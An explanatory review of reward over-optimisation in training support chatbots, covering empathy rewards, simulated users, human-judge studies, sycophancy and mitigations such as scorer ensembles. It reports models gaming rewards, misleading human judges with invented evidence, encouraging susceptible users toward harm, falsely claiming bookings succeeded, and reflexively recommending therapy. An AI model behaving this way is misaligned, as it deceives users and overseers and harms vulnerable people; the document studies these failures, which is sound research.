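DeepSeek-V3 played the users in RLVER's training and, by default, in its evaluation. The test scenarios were new, but any bias in DeepSeek-V3's scoring would carry over to them. If it gave ten points too many whenever a reply praised the user, training would make praise more common, and the same error would inflate the test scores, whatever the topic. The test shows that the chatbot can please new characters played by DeepSeek-V3, but people may react differently.

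The researchers tested how much a chatbot's score depends on the simulated user by building a harsher version, which never reveals its hidden intention and responds well only if the chatbot addresses it. The standard version may cheer up after general encouragement. When given the same sample replies, the standard version reacted positively to 52.4% of them and the harsher one to 33.1%. The best chatbot's score dropped from 79.2 with the standard users to 59.6 with the harsher ones. Some of that drop must come from the test being harder for any chatbot, but the higher score also depends partly on simulated users who are easily pleased.

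Training with the harsher users gave worse results. The resulting chatbot scored 66.4 on the standard benchmark and 44.7 with the harsher users. Without the reasoning step, the standard score was 19.8, barely above the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good replies that the chatbot produces, and a reserved user who rewards few of them gives the chatbot little to learn from.

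A better check is to use a different judge. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, compared RLVER with PERM and other methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model, with three newer language models as judges. EQ-Bench3 is the emotional-intelligence test that PERM's developers used.

| Test and judge | Untrained | RLVER | PERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 9.6 |
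| Sentient Benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 9.3 |
| Sentient Benchmark, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 27.3 |
| EQ-Bench3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| EQ-Bench3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| EQ-Bench3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 34.9 |

RLVER still shows a gain on the Sentient Benchmark with a different judge, so the gain can't be only a quirk of DeepSeek-V3. But it falls from 66 points in the original evaluation to between 33 and 46. On EQ-Bench3 there is almost no gain. In PERM's own evaluation, RLVER scored 61.8, while the best of eight runs of the untrained model scored 61.6. PERM shows the opposite pattern, with moderate gains on EQ-Bench3 and negligible ones with simulated users. Each method mainly improved results on the kind of test that most resembled its own reward.

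### Users who manipulate or resist

Most simulated users are cooperative. They explain their problem, answer questions and feel better when the chatbot is kind. *Can You Break RLVER?* (Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained chatbots in six types of adversarial conversation, with simulated users who, for example, gaslight the chatbot (try to make it doubt what was said), escalate, or press it for unconditional validation. The scoring penalises formulaic replies.

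The final score measures how far the chatbot improved the user's emotional state, and a separate Emotional Consistency Score measures how well it kept track of that state. A chatbot might calm most refund customers with the same gentle tone without recognising which of them had become angry and which had given up.

One evaluation covered 480 conversations with two RLVER models and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without a reasoning step. The RLVER model with PPO and reasoning had a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it did 47% better at detecting hidden intentions. But its emotional tracking was not significantly different from the untrained model's (p = 0.650).

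RLVER kept its advantage with simulated users it had not trained with, which counts in its favour. The result on tracking is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the 480 conversations are split among eight conditions. That is about 60 each if the researchers divided them evenly, and samples of that size can easily miss a modest difference. Deeraj S K and colleagues limit the finding to what can be observed within this family of simulators, and say that it is not evidence about internal understanding or readiness for clinical use.

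The untrained model scored 0.761 with "adversarial" users, far above the 13.3 out of 100 it scored with RLVER's supposedly cooperative ones. The two tests have different scenarios and scoring rules, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but "adversarial" users are evidently not always harder to satisfy.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, started from human experience instead. They asked eight counsellors, all with doctoral-level training in psychology, to play difficult clients with Chinese support chatbots. The researchers identified six kinds of difficulty from these conversations and from interviews:

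- signs of high risk
- minimal engagement
- resistance to help
- withholding of important information
- unstable or intense emotion
- rigid, extremely negative thinking

The counsellors complained that the chatbots gave advice too early, offered template-like validation and took the client's side too strongly. A chatbot can do all three without penalty when a simulated user is cooperative.

Yang's group then built a simulator with most of these behaviours and tested 17 systems on 50 cases, with another language model scoring them from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 did best overall. With difficult users, it scored 3.12 for empathy, 37.6% lower than with ordinary simulated users, and 1.52 for improving the user's mood, 68.9% lower. These percentages imply scores of about 5.0 and 4.9 with ordinary users, so close to the maximum that the test with ordinary users could hardly have distinguished GPT-5.4 from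 a better system. Chatbots specialised in emotional support generally did worst. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, also found hidden drops in performance when they tested seven support models on a more varied set of simulated users.

Yang's simulator itself causes part of the fall in mood. At each turn it has a 30% chance of worsening the user's emotional state, whatever the chatbot has said. In a ten-turn conversation this happens three times on average, and the chance that it never happens is only 3%. The marks can still rank the 17 systems, but they exaggerate how badly each would do with a real difficult client. For safety reasons, the simulator also leaves out deliberate signs of high risk, so it doesn't test the conversations where a bad reply could do the most harm.

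Difficult users can be useful in training as well as testing. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 conversations with ordinary users and 1,000 with difficult ones, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-5.4's replies. In tests with difficult users, the smaller model's score for adapting its strategy was 1.28 before training, 2.14 after training on the ordinary conversations, 2.50 after training on the difficult ones and 2.62 after training on a mixture of the two.

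RLVER's harsher users had the opposite effect, probably because imitation shows the model a good reply to a resistant person, while reinforcement learning requires it to find one by trial and error. A developer might therefore fine-tune a model on difficult conversations before using them in reinforcement learning, although neither study tested this. Yang's experiment didn't optimise against a reward, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would find ways to exploit the difficult users.

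### Marking both sides of the conversation

PERM, by a different Wang and colleagues, is designed to reduce templated sympathy. The language model GPT-4o-mini scores the chatbot's analysis of the user, its reply and the user's likely reaction, and PERM combines the three scores.

A fourth mark comes from the viewpoint of a bystander, who looks for repetition, flattery, padding and factual errors. It can only reduce the reward:

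$$r = r_{\text{emp}} + 0.5\,(r_{\text{bystander}} - 1)$$

Suppose a gushing reply to the refund customer scores 0.9 for empathy but only 0.4 from the bystander, for a reward of 0.6. A plainer reply that scores 0.7 for empathy and gets a perfect score from the bystander receives a higher reward of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues retrained PERM with each mark removed in turn. Without the bystander's mark, the chatbot's warmth on EQ-Bench3 rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 and its demonstrated empathy from 14.3 to 14.6, but its practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5 and its overall score from 66.6 to 64.9. One would expect this pattern if the chatbot were performing empathy for the judge. Removing the mark for analysis lowered the overall score the most, to 62.3. Removing the mark for the user's reaction lowered it by only 1.0 point, and removing the mark for the reply by 0.4. Differences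 that small could be chance, since PERM's EQ-Bench3 scores in the September 2026 comparison had standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.6 points across repeated runs.

PERM's developers also recruited 68 people online to compare replies without knowing which model had written them. The replies responded to two sets of messages, one from EQ-Bench3 and the other from EmpatheticDialogues, the collection of everyday conversations that PERM's training data came from.

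| PERM compared with | Messages | Chose PERM for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | EmpatheticDialogues | 62.5% |
| Untrained model | EQ-Bench3 | 68.8% |
| General-purpose reward model | EmpatheticDialogues | 50.0% |
| General-purpose reward model | EQ-Bench3 | 66.7% |

People therefore confirmed that PERM's replies were better than the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues summarise the study as showing a 70% preference for PERM, but that figure holds only for the more favourable comparisons. On everyday messages, participants found PERM no more empathetic than a chatbot trained on a general-purpose reward model. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so PERM could still be modestly better or worse. The participants judged example conversations rather than receiving support themselves.

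The independent rerun in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* used GPT-4o instead of human judges. The chatbot it trained was still sycophantic, even though the bystander penalises flattery.

### Criteria that change during the conversation

PERM uses the same criteria for every message, so a chatbot can find one style of reply that satisfies them and keep repeating it. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy called CARE. At each turn, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the conversation and writes new criteria under three headings: understanding the user's situation, responding to their feelings, and helping them move forward. It also sets a weight for each heading. A second language model scores the chatbot's replies against these criteria, and the reward is the weighted average of the scores.

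Suppose a sympathetic reply to the refund customer scores 0.5, 1.0 and 0.1 under the three headings, and a practical reply scores 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0. With early weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the sympathetic reply has the higher total, 0.67 to 0.58. If the weights later change to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the practical reply has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.40.

The researchers trained the criteria-writing model on 1,500 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared, rewarding criteria that favoured the preferred reply. When CARE replaced RLVER's emotion score as the reward, the chatbot scored between 91.4 and 98.9 on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the judge. On EQ-Bench3, it scored lower than RLVER for warmth under all three judges but higher overall, so the improvement did not come from extra warmth.

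Changing the criteria alone was not enough. When the criteria-writing model had learned only from the examples, the chatbot scored 28.2 on the Sentient Benchmark under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, below the 46.5 that RLVER achieved with its original reward. The score was 64.2 with the new criteria kept but the weights held fixed, and 41.6 with the weights kept but the criteria held fixed.

In CARE, the model that writes the criteria stays frozen while the chatbot trains, so its mistakes don't get corrected, although its criteria vary with the conversation. In 59.4% of 166 held-out pairs, its criteria favoured the reply that people preferred. In 29.1% they favoured the other reply, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, that is 67% accuracy, no better than the InstructGPT scorers of 2022. CARE makes it harder for a chatbot to exploit one fixed preference, but the chatbot could still exploit errors that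 recur from turn to turn.

The weights may also change too slowly for customer service. On average, responding to feelings had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, when understanding the situation overtook it. Helping the user move forward had a small weight throughout. The chatbot's training conversations were only eight turns long. A customer who wants a payment date by the third message needs the weights to change sooner, although the model did put practical help first in one published example about a leaking pipe.

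CARE has some support from human judges. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology read 30 conversations each and chose the best of three anonymous next replies. Of the 435 choices that were not ties, 51.5% went to CARE, 24.6% to RLVER and 23.9% to MICA, another reinforcement learning method for long support conversations. The test didn't include the model RLVER started from, so it can't show whether people prefer RLVER to that model.

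On the Sentient Benchmark, which uses simulated users, MICA beat RLVER by 18 to 32 points, depending on which of the three judges was used. The same human annotators showed no detectable preference between the two, choosing MICA 104 times and RLVER 107 times. However, they saw one reply at a time, while the benchmark covers whole conversations, so MICA may have strengths that they had no chance to notice.

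## Evidence from human judges, user feedback and a deployed assistant

Almost all the evidence so far comes from models judging other models. The clearest test of whether people see the same rise and fall in quality dates from 2020 and used summaries, not support conversations. Later studies found that people sometimes approve of wrong or harmful replies, so their ratings can rise even when the replies haven't improved.

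### Summaries optimised to different degrees

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a scorer on their choices. To test how far they could optimise against the scorer, they took an early version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and optimised policies against it with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

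With light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, they liked them less than the scorer predicted, and eventually the summaries with higher scores tended to be the ones they liked less. Gao and colleagues plotted the same rise and fall two years later, using a reward model in place of the labellers.

Stiennon's group published samples from a badly over-optimised policy, about 250 nats from the reference. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent and a work computer all included swearing and a complaint that somebody had "stubbornly" done something, and all ended with "pls halp". A developer who read a few of them would have noticed the problem at once.

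Much smaller changes in the penalty also had a large effect on the policies' divergence from the reference. Three policies trained against this scorer with λ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the reference, respectively. Halving λ multiplied the divergence by five, close to the factor of four that the earlier formula predicts for normally distributed scores.

The scorers were also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, a later scorer with 6.7 billion parameters preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Over-optimisation can also happen with a measure that isn't learned. When summaries were optimised for ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, human-rated quality peaked sooner and at a lower level.

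This is still the most direct evidence of the pattern from human judges, but it covers only one early scorer and one task, summarising posts. Labellers can check a summary against the post, but they have to guess how a customer would feel about a support reply.

Few researchers have repeated the test with people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o instead, partly because collecting human ratings is too slow for tracking a training run.

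### When crowdworkers liked a chatbot less than its scorer did

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes chatbots of up to 52 billion parameters trained on dialogue, which is closer to support. For much of training, the gain in their learned score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, so moving from 4 nats to 16 would double the gain.

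They explain the line by arguing that a small change in the policy changes both the score and the square root of the KL divergence in proportion. They also guess that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given divergence, similar to the σ√(2K) bound derived earlier. Neither argument concerns the gold reward, so a straight line on this plot doesn't mean that people like the replies more.

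To check the scorer, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate scorer on each half. They optimised the policy against the first scorer and used the second only for evaluation. The two scorers' results were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first scorer's were higher. Larger scorers were more robust to optimisation than smaller ones, as in Gao's later experiments.

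The gap between the two scorers shows that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. As with a gold reward model, this comparison can't detect errors that both scorers share. For example, it would miss the error if both had learned from the crowdworkers' choices to give higher scores to replies with an extra apology.

Bai's group therefore also asked crowdworkers to talk to versions of the chatbot saved at different points in training. At each turn, a worker saw replies from two versions and chose one. The chatbot improved a lot during training, but by less than its scores predicted. This is a gap between proxy and gold reward, but not yet over-optimisation.

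Much of the gap arose because the chatbot wrote only the final reply in a conversation produced by other models during training, while in the live test the versions being compared wrote every reply. When the researchers ran the scorer on the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were much closer to the workers' choices. A support team could make the same mistake by testing a chatbot only on the next reply in old transcripts, when its customers will have whole conversations with it.

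Crowdworkers also judged best-of-n sampling, and clearly preferred responses chosen with larger n, up to 64, the largest value tested. By the formula given earlier, n = 64 corresponds to about 3.2 nats, where many of the synthetic curves are still rising.

A failure from an earlier stage of the project matters more for support chatbots. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, so a customer annoyed about a late refund might have been told to see a therapist. Bai and colleagues think they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness.

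They trace this partly to how they collected the data. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful of two replies and were not asked what a distressed user needs, so the scorer learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful answer looks like. A stock referral was an easy way to score well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

### Approval without correctness

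People's ratings are imperfect measures of quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers, so they could check each human verdict.

The first task was answering questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice, and a person had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task was programming. A person had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and was allowed to write and run tests. The judges were 35 experienced English readers and ten students who knew Python. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

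For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against a general scorer based on preferences from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and another against a scorer trained on human verdicts for this task. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a scorer, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

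The table compares human judgement before and after reinforcement learning. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general scorer | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific scorer | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
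| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific scorer, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

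Wen and colleagues checked other explanations. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. The judges didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and people were misled far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

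The experiment compared only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether correctness rose and fell in between. It also used small models, hard tasks and tight time limits. Judges with more time would probably catch more errors, although many customers also read support replies quickly.

If Wen's group had used approval as the gold reward, all three runs would have looked like successes. The same could happen with empathy, where there are no correct answers to check ratings against. Even the clinical psychology students who rated PARTNER could judge only how empathetic a reply seemed. A customer who reads "Your refund is on its way" may give full marks, then discover days later that nobody sent the money. Asking the customer again at that point would measure quality better than the first rating.

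### How rewarding approval produces sycophancy

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who are not the group behind the empathy scale. They analysed the comparison data that Anthropic released from its chatbot project. People were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against a scorer sometimes made replies less truthful and more agreeable.

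A small preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose labellers comparing two otherwise equally good replies have a 55% chance of choosing the one that agrees with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scorer learns to give agreement an extra ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight λ then has e^(0.2/λ) times the original odds of agreeing. If the original policy agreed half the time, the optimal one would agree 55% of the time at λ = 1, where the factor is 1.2. At λ = 0.05, one of the values Stiennon's group used, the factor is about 55, and the policy would agree 98% of the time.

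Real training runs may stop well before that optimum, and agreement is rarely the only difference between two replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a chatbot's sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. The paper proposes that a bias in the comparisons passes into the scorer and then into the policy.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because agreement correlates with perceived quality in the labels themselves. That seems right for more labels of the same kind. If a customer believes the refund period is 40 days when it is 14, a thousand more labellers who don't know the policy may also prefer the reply that agrees, but labellers who have the policy in front of them could prefer the correction.

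### Hearts from real users

Companies can also train chatbots on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) did this with Meta's AI chatbot, whose users can put a heart on any reply. They trained a scorer on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart.

Before anyone optimised against the scorer, its average score across ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. None of those versions had been trained directly for hearts. Han's group then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

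| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Effect on helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Small fall |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall |

Users gave more hearts to the chatbots that scored higher, as the scorer predicted. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the chatbots learned to get high scores with replies that users didn't like. But hearts are only a rough measure of whether a reply helped. Users give them to about one reply in 1,000. At that rate, a 28% increase adds 280 hearts per million replies, and what users thought of almost all the other replies is unknown.

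People often used the heart to end a conversation on a pleasant note. Under stronger optimisation, the chatbot began adding repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", even though the training included a KL penalty. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. A customer still waiting for a refund would probably not want these farewells or this tone.

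Han and colleagues consider the version with the smaller weight the better balance. The comparison isolates the effect of the user signal much better than most deployed systems allow, but it can't show where real quality peaks. The helpfulness and safety results came from scorers, and nobody asked users whether the chatbot had solved their problem.

### A small share of susceptible users

Training on user feedback becomes more dangerous when some users reward replies that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users, because testing it on real people would be unethical. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with prior safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another model marked especially good and bad conversations, and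 the researchers trained the chatbot on those marks.

In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. They gave positive feedback when it encouraged them, and within a few rounds it learned to do so and stopped mentioning the risks. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, much as a support chatbot might claim to have sent a refund.

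Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers split the therapy users into a majority who gave higher marks for sound advice and a minority who gave higher marks for encouragement. The conversations included background details that suggested whether a person was independent or easily led by the chatbot. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

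A chatbot can do this because it can give different replies to different people. Encouraging the susceptible 2% of users raises its reward from them without lowering its reward from the other 98%. Average user ratings would go up, and a developer who read 20 random conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none from the susceptible group.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. However, the chatbot did better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer without being much safer. When only 2% of users were susceptible, those tests showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original, even without added safety data.

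The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

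The researchers also let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a developer who checks written reasoning for signs of bad intent could miss the problem. The reasoning may also not reflect what produced the reply.

Training on fresh feedback helped in the experiments on repeated data collection, but not here. Each round used new feedback on the chatbot's latest replies, yet the susceptible users kept rewarding the same harmful behaviour. New labels correct a scorer's mistakes about what people prefer, which doesn't help when the preference itself is harmful.

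The study can't show how many real users would behave like this, and the researchers say their simulated feedback isn't representative of users in general. The therapy conversations lasted only one exchange. In longer conversations, real users would have more chances to notice that something was wrong, but the chatbot would also have more chances to influence them. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result did not depend on one small model.

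### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

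OpenAI already trained its models with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked a reply. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, such as to how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable replies.

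Before release, offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI chose to trust the positive results from users over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

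The company first changed the model's standing instructions, late on Sunday 27 April, and then restored the previous version over about 24 hours. In its first public statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account announced several changes to the release process:

- Problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, can block a release even if A/B tests look good.
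- Sycophancy tests become part of the checks before release.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Spot checks by people count for more in the final decision.

These were commitments made within days of the incident, and the two statements contain no evidence on how well they worked.

The incident shows that a major developer could release a clearly sycophantic chatbot after its offline tests and user trial had both looked good, but not that the thumbs signal caused the change. Testing every combination of just the three changes OpenAI named would mean training eight versions, and the company published no such comparison. It also didn't publish scores, user ratings or KL divergence from different points in training, so outsiders can't tell whether quality rose and then fell as in Gao's curves. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the experiments above,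 but it is the company's own early account of its mistake.

Meta's experiment with hearts is more informative about the user signal, because the three chatbots differed only in the weight given to that signal. The GPT-4o case adds evidence from a real release, where the people responsible must decide whether a vague human objection outweighs good metrics.

### What a warm style can cost

Training a chatbot to sound warm can also make it less accurate, even without a scorer to exploit. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The training set had 3,667 pairs of messages, according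 to the study's 2025 version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The study used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, so the models had no scorer to exploit. It therefore measures the drawbacks of a warm style and is not a case of over-optimisation.

The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on the medical questions. The abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points.

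The gap in error rate between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 percentage points when the message expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and adding emotion raised this gap to 12.1. A warm chatbot is therefore most likely to mislead a customer who is sad and already mistaken, for example about the refund policy.

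Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether warmth itself was responsible:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training damaged general ability | Tests of broad knowledge and mathematics | Little change, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test |
| Training weakened safeguards | Requests for harmful help | Similar refusal rates |
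| Warm replies were shorter | Adjusting for length | Errors still rose by 7.0 points |
| Any fine-tuning would do this | Training three of the models on cold versions of the same replies | Errors changed by between +3 and −13 points |

The cold versions are the strongest control, because they used the same conversations and the same training method. But rewriting a reply in a cold style may also make it more direct, and directness could help accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in ways other than warmth. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without any training, produced a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy.

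Training a chatbot on an empathy score could make its replies less accurate, even if the score measured warmth perfectly. If warm text in the training data tends to avoid contradicting people, a chatbot that learns to write warmly may also learn to avoid contradicting them.

The independent rerun of PERM's training slightly improved the chatbot's answers to medical questions, so the loss isn't inevitable. PERM's reward penalised factual errors, whereas Ibrahim's models only imitated warm replies, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this penalty explains the different results.

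## Trials of ways to detect and reduce over-optimisation

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a chatbot from its starting model, but it doesn't correct flaws in the score. Researchers have therefore tried to make the score harder to exploit by combining several scorers, capping or reshaping the reward, restricting the information a scorer uses, and training scorers on misleading text. None of the trials below used an empathy scorer, and most used other models to judge the results.

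### Combining several scorers

If five scorers make different mistakes, a reply that scores too high on one may not score too high on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a version of Gao's synthetic experiment. It used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and groups of five small scorers, called ensembles. The scorers in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

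One trial compared three ways of combining scores from several scorers: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five scorers all give 0.8 to a reply that tells the customer when the refund will arrive, but give 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 to a reply that offers only effusive sympathy. The sympathetic reply has the higher average, 1.0, because one scorer badly overrates it. Its lowest score is 0.4, and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves about 0.5. Both are below 0.8, so the two more cautious methods favour the useful reply.

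With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a typical single scorer when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The gold score did not decline with either cautious method, even with 12,500 replies per prompt (8.4 nats), but plain averaging did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) to eliminate it. A single scorer needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which significantly reduced quality. With noisy labels, the variance among the scorers grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their average score, compared with about 20% when the reward penalised variance. The policy trained on the average evidently moved towards replies that only some of the scorers overrated.

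An ensemble of five requires training five scorers and running all of them on every reply. Coste and colleagues consider the extra computing relatively modest because every scorer starts from the same pretrained model, and they found that four scorers worked about as well as five. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the extra memory and computing as a drawback and explores a way to estimate uncertainty from a single scorer.

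### When every scorer makes the same mistake

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from several.

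Although the scorers were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, two scorers from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 replies more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained scorers worked better. With the largest scorers and best-of-n sampling, the summaries they selected beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for single scorers. However, few support teams could afford to pretrain five language models.

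Combining scores also requires a common zero point, which pairwise training doesn't provide. If one scorer placed all its scores for a message 100 points above the others', taking the lowest score would ignore that scorer. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that kept the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

Even the best ensembles failed when their members shared an error. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of replies did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A support chatbot trained that way might stop giving refund dates to avoid getting them wrong.

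None of the three ways of combining scores helps here. If all five scorers rate the stacked sympathy between 2.9 and 3.1, the average is about 3, the lowest score is 2.9 and the variance is almost zero. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies in the training data, but underestimate it far from those data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy converges on the one that is optimal for the scorers' average reward, including any bias they share. Five classifiers trained on the Sharma scale, for example, would all ignore a payment date.

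### Capping and reshaping the reward

Developers often add several scores together, and each may stop tracking quality at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) identify this point for each score and train the policy to reach it but not exceed it.

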